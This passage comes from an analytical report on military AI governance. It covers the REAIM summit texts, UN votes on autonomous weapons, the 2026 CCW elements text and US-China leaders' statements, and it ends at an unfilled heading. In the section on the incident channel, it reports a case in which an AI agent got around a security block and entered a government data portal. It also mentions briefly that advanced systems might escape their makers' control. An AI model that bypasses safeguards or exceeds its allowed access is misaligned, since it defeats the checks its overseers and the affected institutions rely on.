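This text, Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026), is the most practical of the three. It recommends keeping audit trails, reporting incidents and reviewing operations afterwards, and suggests that each defence ministry appoint a senior official for responsible AI. It proposes that countries voluntarily exchange information, visit each other's facilities and arrange ways to communicate in a crisis. It also warns that very rapid advances, up to "Artificial Superintelligence", could outpace methods for testing whether a system is reliable.

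The crisis arrangements could be useful between rivals. If a software fault sent a drone across a border, for example, its owner could quickly explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But such arrangements are most useful to countries that might fight each other, and the two most powerful possible adversaries had not endorsed the text.

The text emphasises that decision-support systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". It ties the degree of human involvement to the situation, what the system does, and human factors such as training and fatigue. This addresses the problem of officers who approve a machine's recommendations by reflex more directly than the earlier texts did. But the text drops the nuclear clause, Seoul's phrase about control over the use of force, and any mention of the Political Declaration.

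The Global Commission had recommended a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singaporean institute RSIS, found this recommendation missing from the third summit's outcome, along with the Commission's proposals for a permanent dialogue mechanism and a central network of experts. The summit also ended without naming a host for a fourth.

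### Why Washington and Beijing stayed out

The Dutch and Spanish lists of endorsing countries confirm the US and Chinese positions in 2023 and 2026. For the Seoul summit, South Korea's foreign ministry gave the total number of endorsing countries, and Daum and AFP reported what the US and China did. RSIS reports the same positions for all three summits.

| Summit | Closing text | Countries attending | Endorsing states | United States | China |
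|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 80 | 57 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 96 | 61 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 85 | 35 at the close, later 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

#### What the governments said

China does not appear to have publicly explained in detail why it stayed out of the Declaration or why it declined the texts in Seoul and A Coruña.

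No American statement specifically about A Coruña has been found. The closest is the US explanation of its October 2025 vote against a UN resolution on military AI, quoted by Just Security. The administration warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI and American forces. It also argued that deciding the technology's future at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

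These objections do not apply well to the Pathways to Action, which creates no institution and leaves every measure to national governments. But the text notes the adoption of the UN resolution that the United States had opposed a few months earlier. The administration considered that resolution a step towards global control, so it had some reason not to endorse a document that presented it as progress.

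#### How analysts explain it

In Wang's report on the Declaration, analysts suggested that China was more interested in taking part in multilateral discussions than in limiting its military options. That would also fit its behaviour in Seoul, where it joined the ministerial dialogue but declined to endorse the text.

Just Security gives a more precise explanation for Seoul, that China objected mainly to the wording on nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. If Just Security is right, China is unlikely to have been objecting to human control itself. It may have objected to the clause's wider scope, which included actions that inform a decision, or to accepting such a commitment in a forum that American allies had set up. Beijing has confirmed neither reading.

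RSIS offers a more general explanation for the missing nuclear clause in A Coruña, which is that nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. This cannot fully explain the omission, because four nuclear-armed states, the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan, had endorsed the clause in Seoul. Removing it also did not win China back, if that was the organisers' aim.

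Analysts attribute much of the wider fall in support to Trump's effect on alliances. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that delegates said tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly argued that governments unsure where they stand with Washington find it hard to sign principles it might oppose.

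The official lists partly support this. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which rely heavily on American protection against Russia, all endorsed the Call to Action, but none is on the A Coruña list. Finland, Norway and Romania are on it, however, so dependence on the United States does not by itself explain which countries are missing.

RSIS also blames the long delay before the summit and worsening US–China relations. It rejects the idea that a parallel UN process drew support away, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored that process too.

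Rivalry is another obstacle. Pandey reported that the Dutch defence minister described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Every government would be better off if all accepted limits, but each fears being the only one to do so. A voluntary text does little to remove that fear because it gives governments no way to check on each other.

### Do voluntary norms lead to law or replace it?

Supporters of voluntary texts often point to the poor prospects for a treaty. RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) argued that a binding agreement may not come soon, if at all, so managing military AI may depend on norms that discourage bad behaviour. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, described the Declaration as a blueprint for a growing consensus that would make the use of military AI safer and more stable.

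The best argument for this approach is that it helps countries prepare for a treaty. RSIS points out that only a few countries can conduct legal reviews of new weapons. If a treaty required such reviews now, many of its parties could not carry them out. Working groups and regional workshops can train the lawyers, testers and officers that a treaty would need, even before diplomats agree on a definition. Voluntary texts also cover decision support, which the Geneva talks leave aside.

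Voluntary limits on weapons have come before law in the past. In the early 1990s several governments, including the United States, stopped exporting anti-personnel mines, and in 1997 many countries agreed to a treaty banning them. The precedent is mixed because the United States never joined the treaty. REAIM has also contributed to UN work on military AI. After the Seoul summit, the Netherlands and South Korea took the subject to the General Assembly, which later agreed to hold informal discussions in Geneva in June 2026.

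Campaigners for a treaty object to testing and training only when these are offered in place of prohibitions, especially by a government that opposes a treaty. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* reports that an official of Stop Killer Robots called the draft Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine the effort towards a treaty. It also observes that the non-binding approach implies that existing law is adequate, which is the point in dispute.

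On this view, a voluntary text makes it easier for governments to deflect pressure for a ban. A minister pressed by parliament to support one can point to an endorsement that doesn't require the armed forces to give up anything. The text can also make it seem normal to use weapons that it asks governments only to test. Stop Killer Robots (2026) wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, which neither the Declaration nor any of the REAIM texts does. Bruun and colleagues cite a related concern from a 2025 report by the UN secretary-general that initiatives outside the UN could fragment the debate and weaken more inclusive efforts.

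Events since 2023 support the campaigners' doubts about how long voluntary commitments last. The Declaration's meetings stopped within about two years of the first endorsements, when a new president took office. A president can also leave a treaty, but has to do so openly, so other governments know the country is no longer bound.

There is less evidence that voluntary texts have replaced a treaty. The United States and other countries had already blocked moves towards binding rules in 2021, before the Declaration existed. Austria agreed to help lead the Declaration's working groups while also sponsoring UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, so a government can pursue both. Neither side has shown whether less committed governments would have pushed for a treaty without a milder text to endorse.

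Progress on a treaty could also affect the voluntary process. Just Security's analysts expected stronger calls for treaty talks in the General Assembly if the Geneva experts did not receive a full negotiating mandate in November 2026. Governments would then be unlikely to agree to a second formal process on military AI in general. They might merge the two subjects, or give REAIM less attention while they dealt with autonomous weapons.

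## From 2023 to October 2026: the UN votes and the agreed text on autonomous weapons

The voluntary texts left open whether states should negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, and two forums addressed that question in November 2023. On 1 November, the General Assembly's First Committee approved its first resolution on the subject. On 17 November, the CCW's parties told their Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as Human Rights Watch (2024) reported. The United States, Russia and China could each block any sentence in the CCW talks in Geneva, but not a General Assembly resolution.

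### The four resolutions

The Assembly votes on each text twice. The First Committee, on which all member states sit, votes in the autumn, and the plenary takes the final vote, usually in December. The table gives votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Year | First Committee | Plenary | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 (1 November) | 152–4–11 (22 December) | For | Abstained | Against |
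| 2024 | 161–3–13 (5 November) | 166–3–15 (2 December) | For | Not against | Against |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 (6 November) | 164–6–7 (1 December) | Against | Abstained | Against |
| 2026 | 163–5–9, as reported (29 October) | No vote reported | Against, as reported | Abstained, as reported | Against, as reported |

China was not among the three opponents in 2024, but the totals alone do not show whether it abstained or voted in favour.

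The 2026 result is the least certain. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* confirms the 163 votes in favour, but no official UN record of the vote has been found, so the rest of the tally and the three countries' positions are provisional. No report of a plenary vote has appeared either, although the plenary voted on 1 or 2 December in the two previous years.

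The sponsors asked for more each year. In 2023 they mainly wanted the secretary-general to collect governments' views and report on them, according to the UN summary in the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Even so, the committee held eleven separate votes on parts of the text before approving it as a whole. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York open to every state, including those outside the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). In 2025 the Assembly called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing their elements "with a view to future negotiations".

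Support has been broad throughout, but vote totals are comparable only at the same stage. In 2023, twelve fewer countries voted yes in the plenary than in committee. The plenary vote took place three days before Christmas, so absences are a more likely explanation than changes of mind. In 2024, five more countries voted yes in the plenary than in committee, according to the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Committee support fell from 164 in 2023 to 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025, then recovered to 163 in 2026.

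Some countries also changed position in ways the totals don't show. India voted against the 2023 text in committee but neither opposed nor abstained in the December 2025 plenary vote. Israel abstained in 2023 and voted against in 2025. The most consequential change was by the United States.

### Why the three powers voted as they did

The United States voted for the resolution in the plenary on 2 December 2024 and against it in committee on 6 November 2025. Between the two votes, Trump returned to office and the sponsors strengthened the text by mentioning negotiations, so it is unclear from the vote alone which change mattered more.

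Other votes suggest that the main reason was the change of government. The United States also switched from yes to no on a separate resolution on military AI in general, which called for nothing stronger than informal discussions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. On 29 October 2026 it cast the only vote against a resolution on illegal trade in small arms, which the committee had approved without a vote in each of the four previous years, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). American votes against resolutions on autonomous weapons therefore partly reflect opposition to UN disarmament texts in general.

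No American explanation devoted to the autonomous weapons resolution has been found. The nearest is the United States' *Explanation of vote* on the 2025 military AI text, in which the delegation said it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It called the United States the "gold standard" for using AI and pointed out that its defence department had been the first in the world to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons. It also welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". That left room for talks between leaders, so opposing the resolution was consistent with reaching an understanding with Xi a year later.

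Russia has opposed the resolutions from the start. In 2023 its delegate, Mr Belousov, told the First Committee that Russia would vote against the whole draft and separately against four of its paragraphs, according to the official UN record. In Geneva in September 2026 another Russian delegate said that the CCW was the best platform for the subject and that discussing it elsewhere would be counterproductive. Russia can veto decisions in the CCW, and it opposes new binding rules there too.

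As far as is known, China has not published a detailed explanation of its abstentions. At the same September meeting, its delegate supported "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the Convention". Abstaining fits that position because China can favour new rules in principle without encouraging the Assembly to take over from the CCW.

### Military AI and nuclear command

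On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly also adopted a resolution on the related subject of military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Burundi, Israel and North Korea voted against. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, so it apparently voted in favour. Discussions followed in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, and Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, described them as the first such gathering under UN auspices.

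The resolution on AI in nuclear command, new in 2025, was more divisive, passing by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain and France, but not China. In the resolution, the Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI.

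The United States, Britain and France had all endorsed a nuclear clause in Seoul a year earlier, so they presumably did not object to human control itself. The resolution differs from that clause in two ways that might explain their votes. It applies to whole systems, from communication links to warning networks, and it presents human control as an interim measure "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a goal for which nuclear-armed states resist setting a timetable. They may also just not have wanted the Assembly to set rules for their arsenals.

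### How the rolling text took shape

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the expert group in Geneva, spent the first session of 2024 collecting proposals. At the second session he suggested working from a "rolling text", a single draft that he would revise after each round of comments. This gave him considerable influence over the wording, although any party could still reject the result.

He divided the early versions into "boxes", one for each broad subject, so that delegations could discuss the definition without reopening the section on accountability. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a version from November 2024, revisions of individual boxes in March 2025 and a full update that May. According to Acheson's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (2026), he explained further changes to observers on 28 January 2026. The boxes were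 removed in June, and in July the text became part of the draft final report. The group met formally for 30 days over three years, with many informal consultations in between.

The December 2025 draft included the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A government could therefore accept a paragraph in spring and reopen it in the last week if it disliked a different paragraph. The rule encourages trade-offs, but it also gives governments a reason to hold back objections until time is short.

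Delegates spent much of their time on individual words. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping "lethal" in the description of the weapons, while most states wanted to delete it, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Delegates also disagreed over whether an autonomous weapon must "identify" a target as well as "select" and "engage" it. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* reports that In den Bosch dropped "identify" in May 2025. The word was back in the December draft.

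The word matters because each added verb narrows the category. Suppose analysts have identified a column of vehicles as enemy armour, and a missile then selects one and hits it. The missile has selected and engaged a target, but people identified it. If a weapon must identify, select and engage targets to count as autonomous, the missile's owner can argue that it does not qualify.

On 5 September 2025 Brazil read a statement on behalf of 42 countries, which called the text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and said they were ready to begin, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later more than 70 states had taken this position, by Stop Killer Robots' count, including 66 of the 128 parties to the CCW. A group that size might carry a vote in the General Assembly, but the CCW decides by consensus, so the group was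 no closer to a negotiating mandate than the original 42 had been.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The group adopted its report on the evening of 4 September 2026. The text begins with a description of the weapons. States can revise this description, which in den Bosch called a "working characterization". It covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

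The group considered basing the description on a system's purpose or primary function but based it on capability instead, according to the United Nations transcript. If a drone built for remote control also has a mode in which it hunts for targets by itself, its maker cannot exclude it from the category by calling that mode secondary.

The four governments kept the word "lethal", but it has little effect. Under the December draft, a weapon belongs in the category even if people use it only to injure or to damage objects. In den Bosch read the final text similarly, as including any system with the relevant capability when someone uses it. The Phalanx therefore qualifies, although it is designed to hit missiles.

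The most important change since December is the exception for attacks on a specific group of targets that people themselves have determined. The earlier draft said only that a weapon remains autonomous if a person sets the parameters of its targets. The exception brings the UN text closer to the Pentagon's directive. It is not publicly known who proposed it.

On the last day, delegations were still asking what "specific group of targets" meant, and in den Bosch had to explain it orally. Future negotiators can cite his explanation, but it is not part of the adopted wording. EJIL: Talk! published a legal analysis of the passage in 2026, titled *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems: Consensus Without Agreement?*

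Even with the exclusion, the text covers far more than China's five characteristics do. It includes the radar-hunting drone that nobody can call back, which China's proposed ban would not have covered. But China gave up little by accepting this, because the characterisation only determines which weapons the rest of the text applies to and does not ban them.

### Prohibitions and limits

The text follows the two-tier approach of banning some autonomous weapons outright and restricting the rest. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS set out the prohibitions most fully. It banned the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. It also banned using autonomous weapons to attack civilians, or when their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires.

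The ban on unpredictable effects matters most in practice. Suppose a drone's software kept learning in flight, so that after an hour nobody could predict which vehicles it would identify as tanks. Under the ban, an army could conclude that using the drone was unlawful before it hit a school bus. A lawyer could reach the same conclusion from existing law, but would need a longer argument.

All of these are bans on use. The December draft also said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that could not comply with humanitarian law, except in small numbers for training and countermeasures. In den Bosch removed that paragraph on 3 September. In a session transcribed by the United Nations, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already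 have. He suggested that future negotiators could return to it. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address transfers and the risk of diversion.

Without that paragraph, the text has the same gap as China's 2018 proposal, because it bans the use of certain weapons but lets states develop and store them.

For weapons that remain lawful, the draft relied on limits to targets, time, area and the number of attacks. A force using the radar-hunting drone might program it to attack one radar within a 20-kilometre square in the next two hours. The force would also have to be able to deactivate the drone in time "and/or" fit it with a way to destroy or disable itself. Because of that "and/or", a drone without a radio link could comply if it destroyed itself after two hours, even though nobody could call it back before then if the enemy surrendered.

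Measures of this kind were still in the text during the last week. In a statement to the session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep the ability to deactivate a weapon and the assurance that only a human can change its targets and mission parameters. Turkey accepted the paragraph on mission parameters with the reservation that a weapon may still act autonomously within parameters a person approved earlier, for example to navigate or protect itself. Such actions make up most of what the drone does on its two-hour flight.

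### Automation bias, testing and responsibility

The December draft also called on states to run realistic simulations, train operators and commanders, and reduce unintended bias, including bias in data sets. It called on them to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible" but did not suggest how. Training is only a partial answer, because an officer who has learned that a system makes mistakes may still approve a target without checking it after dozens of others have looked correct.

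In den Bosch softened a related requirement on 3 September. The earlier text required states to ensure that operators and others understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects. He changed this to a requirement that they can be understood, because actual understanding is difficult to ensure. The new wording is easier to satisfy because it concerns the weapon more than the person using it. An army might comply with that paragraph by choosing an understandable weapon, even if the crew using it did not understand it, though this would conflict with the training provisions.

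The text is firmer on responsibility. Under the December draft, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain accountable for their decisions about these weapons, because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". They should use the weapons within a responsible human chain of command, with interfaces that people can understand. States must have a way to investigate attacks that may have broken the law. The draft of 3 September kept human accountability and the chain of command, which Armenia welcomed.

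The provision on legal reviews may have become more binding. In December the draft said that states "should" examine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. On the last day, Turkey listed the paragraph on legal reviews among those worded with "must". But Turkey also said that each state would conduct such reviews according to its own obligations. A state with no duty to review new weapons could therefore accept "must" without starting to review them.

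### What happened to "context-appropriate human judgement and control"

The passage on the human role was the most disputed. In December 2025 the draft said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to ensure that autonomous weapons and their effects complied with international law. The phrase was still in the text when the experts met in March 2026.

The wording changed during the final session. In the last week, Human Rights Watch "strongly" recommended linking the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control", which suggests that the text under discussion no longer did so. On 4 September Turkey referred to "control and human judgment", and in den Bosch spoke of "such control and human judgment" when he presented the adopted report the following week. Neither used "context-appropriate".

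| | December 2025 draft | Adopted text, as the chair and Turkey described it |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Control and human judgment |
| What "human" describes | Judgement and control | Judgment only, on a literal reading |
| Reference to context | In the phrase itself | Not in the phrase |
| Purpose | Compliance with international law, in particular humanitarian law | Compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict |

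The importance of moving one adjective depends on how much a government wants to exploit the change. A state could argue that "control" includes automatic safeguards, such as software that stops a drone from leaving its assigned area. A critic would reply that people wrote that software and chose the area, so the control is still human. But that is true of any weapon, and the requirement has little force if control exercised months earlier in a laboratory is enough. The new phrase also attaches "human" to "judgment", the word American officials had always preferred.

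Dropping "context-appropriate" could also make the text stricter, because a commander under fire might have used the phrase to justify less control than usual. But the new wording no longer states that some settings, such as a crowded city, call for more control than others.

The purpose of the requirement may also have narrowed. Human Rights Watch had welcomed a reference to all applicable international law because it would include human rights law. The phrase that in den Bosch used later, "international law applicable in armed conflict", makes it less obvious that human rights law is included. Human rights law still applies during wars, but states disagree about how far.

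Turkey tried to settle the meaning in advance by stating that the references to control and human judgment created no standard beyond existing humanitarian law and did not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. This reading does not bind other governments, but it shows that a state could join the consensus while believing that the central passage changed nothing.

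### The last week in Geneva

The session began on 31 August, with about 30 hours of formal meeting time. Before states had discussed the text, Russia threatened to reopen the procedure. Its delegate warned that Russia would consider its agreement to the rules of procedure void if campaign groups, which attend as observers, politicised the work or accused states, according to the United Nations transcript.

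In den Bosch circulated a new draft on Thursday 3 September. Most of the delegations that spoke first were ready to accept it, though few were enthusiastic. South Korea and Canada could accept it unchanged. Switzerland called it a "possible landing zone" and a minimum basis for going further, and warned that more deletions would endanger the whole package. Brazil agreed. France said that the text was not a treaty and that states could refine it later.

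He then moved the paragraphs on the human role to an informal meeting that evening. This is normal in diplomacy, since delegates make concessions more easily off the record, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing who asked for which change in the most important passages. In open session he generally attributed objections to "some delegations".

Campaigners accused the United States and Russia of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A few days later, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had made "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs, but did not name those delegations. The campaigners' accusation fits the long US and Russian opposition to a treaty, and some of the changes suited both governments, but there is little public evidence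 of what each demanded.

The delegates had not finished by Friday evening. In den Bosch suspended the meeting, "stopped the clock" so that the mandate would not run out, and called them back for 7.30 pm. They adopted the report that night. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states, the number of parties to the CCW, had reached consensus. Under the consensus rule, this means that no party blocked the report, though governments may not have approved every paragraph.

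### What governments said they had agreed to

The reactions show that states still disagreed considerably despite the consensus. Turkey spoke shortly before the adoption because it could not speak afterwards. It called the elements "a significant achievement", but insisted that the group's work should not become a step towards a legally binding instrument. It said it would treat the text as a "technical reference", and that nothing in the report limited research or industry, or obliged anyone to share source code or training data.

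Other governments gave their views the following week at a preparatory meeting, which the United Nations transcribed. Russia welcomed the report and hoped that the November conference would endorse it. It described human control as important for complying with the law, but said that each state should decide what form that control takes. It also stressed the advantages of autonomous weapons and wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions".

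In a short statement, China's delegate welcomed the adoption and looked forward to reaching a "mutually acceptable mandate" for the next step by consensus. The statement did not mention a treaty, human control or the kinds of weapon that China wanted to ban. It committed China to less than the country's 2022 working paper had, and left China free to accept either negotiations or more talks.

No American statement on the adoption has been found. The United States did not block the report, but its views on the wording, such as the phrase "control and human judgment", have to be inferred from older documents.

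### Does the text add anything to existing law?

Much of the agreed text restates existing humanitarian law, which disappoints those who wanted new limits. Attacks on civilians and indiscriminate weapons were already illegal before September 2026. Before the final session, the ICRC (2026) asked states to keep the existing elements and, in any binding instrument, to add its proposed ban on targeting people and its proposed rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. Either addition might require a state that already obeyed the law to give something up.

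In den Bosch did not claim that the text went that far. He called it "a monumental result", but also said that each delegation had made difficult concessions and that the work was not complete. The group's mandate was to formulate elements by consensus, so a party that opposed new obligations could have blocked any text that contained them. An agreed restatement was therefore probably close to the most he could get.

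A restatement can still be useful. Humanitarian law requires feasible precautions but does not mention limits on the area or duration of an autonomous attack. The text lists such limits, so military lawyers can ask for specific restrictions and critics can cite the text when a force ignores them. The shared description of the weapons is also new. For years, governments could agree that "lethal autonomous weapons" were worrying while meaning quite different things by the term.

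These gains are modest if each government interprets the text as Turkey did, but they would be larger if states used it as the first draft of a protocol, as its supporters wanted. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report was a sufficient foundation for negotiations, although it did not reflect all the experts' progress.

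The experts asked the November review conference to endorse the elements and to decide by consensus how their work should continue, but they did not recommend negotiations. Austria argued that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve none of the outstanding disputes. Russia wanted such a mandate. In November the parties agreed to more talks without a firm commitment to binding rules.

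## From November 2024 to November 2026: the leaders' statements from Lima to Shenzhen

While delegates in Geneva argued over definitions, Biden and Xi reached an understanding on military AI in a single meeting in Lima in November 2024, and both governments published it. According to Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi also reached one in a single meeting in Shenzhen two years later, but the Chinese account of that meeting does not mention armed forces.

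### Lima: the decision to use nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met on 16 November 2024 during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, about two months before Biden left office. They affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. They signed no joint text, but the White House and the Chinese government each included the commitment in its own account of the meeting, so neither could easily deny it later. CCTV's *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report on AI and relations with Washington, still listed both points in October 2026 as confirmed by the two presidents.

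The nuclear commitment covers one decision and specifies that humans must control it. The general commitment on military AI is much looser, because it does not mention human control and lets each government judge what is prudent. Lima therefore required no human involvement in a conventional attack, such as a drone strike on a ship. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, would fill that gap, but he spoke of humans being "involved", which is weaker than the control specified in Lima's nuclear commitment.

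The statement had little visible follow-up. Biden and Xi had agreed to government talks on AI after they met near San Francisco in 2023. Officials held a first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and discussed the technology's risks and its global governance. CCTV's history of the talks lists no second round before Trump took office. In Lima, the presidents had not set up a body to work out what human control meant in practice, and neither government had to show the other how it organised its nuclear command.

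### Busan and Beijing

After Trump returned to office, he and Xi first met in October 2025 in Busan, South Korea. CCTV's history of the AI talks omits that meeting and resumes in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing and the two leaders agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. Biden and Xi had agreed to the same kind of dialogue in 2023, but it had lapsed, so the new agreement largely restored it.

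AI was a minor subject in Beijing. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* described technology issues as "lightly" discussed and noted that neither government's readout explicitly mentioned competition over technology.

How the two governments reported the Beijing summit is more useful for understanding Shenzhen. Salát writes in *Much Ado About Nothing* that they issued no joint statement, held no joint press conference and signed no agreements. A speaker in CFR's *Making Sense of the Trump Xi Summit* said that on the second day neither side had released much of a readout, and journalists relied on interviews with Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer.

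The White House fact sheet published on 17 May reported that Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). Xi may well have said something similar in private, but an American report that the two leaders agreed does not establish that China accepts a commitment.

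### September 2026: a dialogue, a channel and a new name

Xi made a state visit to Washington in late September. Afterwards the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which lists three results on AI. The two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The leaders also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for AI, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

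The new name was Trump's idea. According to CCTV, he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and on 29 September he signed an order telling the US government to stop using the old term. China did not adopt the new name. In its report on the September agreement, CCTV referred to a dialogue on "artificial intelligence" and a channel for "artificial intelligence" incidents. The name makes no substantive difference, but this is another case in which the White House announced an agreement and Chinese state media continued as before.

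CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced the channel, which makes it better established. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, told CCTV that he understood it was already running.

The White House said the next exchange in the dialogue would take place by November 2026, and Yonhap thought this probably meant the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. As of 20 November, it was unclear whether a separate session had taken place, according to EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026).

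American officials also set a limit on what the talks could become. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

### Does the channel cover military AI?

Stan pointed out that the White House did not define "incident" in the fact sheet. CCTV described two cases from 2026 that show how much depends on the definition.

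In June an OpenAI agent that was collecting Australian health data ran into a security block, got around it and entered a government data portal. If an American company's agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, both governments would presumably call it an AI incident. In September CNN reported a military case in which a chatbot misidentified a merchant ship's cargo for an American intelligence analyst. US forces were preparing to board the ship, which they suspected of carrying nuclear material, when an officer rechecked the report and found the error. If the ship had been Chinese and US forces had boarded it, Washington would have needed to explain itself quickly, but it is unclear whether it would have used the AI channel.

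Some evidence suggests that the AI channel might cover military incidents. Before the summit, American negotiators proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats, Stan reported, and armed sailors boarding a ship because of a software error could qualify. But in September the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which CBS News reported as a separate item. The Treasury's leading role in setting up the AI channel also suggests a civilian purpose. The channel is probably meant mainly for cyberattacks and runaway AI agents, with the armed forces using their own lines, but neither government is known to have confirmed this.

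Even a channel that covered military AI would not restrict the technology's use. An OpenAI executive, Chris Lehane, told CCTV that the company had discussed something like a "red phone", the popular name for the link that opened between Washington and Moscow in August 1963. That link, an encrypted telegraph system, let leaders clear up a misunderstanding before it turned into a war, but it did not limit what either side could build or fire.

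### Shenzhen, 19 November: what was said before and during the meeting

On 19 November, the day of his meeting with Xi, Trump told the APEC leaders in Shenzhen that he would block any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and that people had to be careful with it.

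Trump's objection to worldwide rules for the technology did not rule out an understanding with Xi. A year earlier, the American delegation at the UN had left open the possibility of talks between governments.

Trump also gave Fox News a live interview from Shenzhen, which the White House publicised in *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026). The interview is unlikely to settle what Trump and Xi agreed, because it aired on the morning of 19 November in Shenzhen (the evening of the 18th in the United States) and the two leaders did not meet until that afternoon.

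Xinhua, China's official news agency, published accounts of the meeting in two languages within hours. According to its English report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The report, which the Chinese armed forces' English-language news site also carried, does not mention weapons, military decisions or autonomy.

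The Chinese version, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* by the Xinhua reporters 杨 and 王 (2026), is fuller. Xi's sentence on AI comes at the end of his remarks, after Taiwan, trade, drugs and online fraud. In this account, Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The reporters used that term only for Trump's words and used "artificial intelligence" for Xi's.

In both versions, Xi called for human control of AI, but the two sides agreed only to draw up an action plan for a "constructive" relationship "of strategic stability", China's preferred description of relations with Washington. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account likewise describes no specific safety mechanism that the leaders had agreed on.

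Xi's phrase was not new either. At the White House in September, he had urged Trump to keep AI under human control, as the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) recorded. Read literally, "AI always remains under human control" would include military AI. But Xi linked it to safety risks in general, so it could equally refer to the fear that advanced systems will escape their makers' control. The statement is not a promise about military decisions, though it is compatible with one.

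Trump gave a third version the same day, saying only that he and Xi had agreed AI guardrails were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### The three-way declaration with Putin

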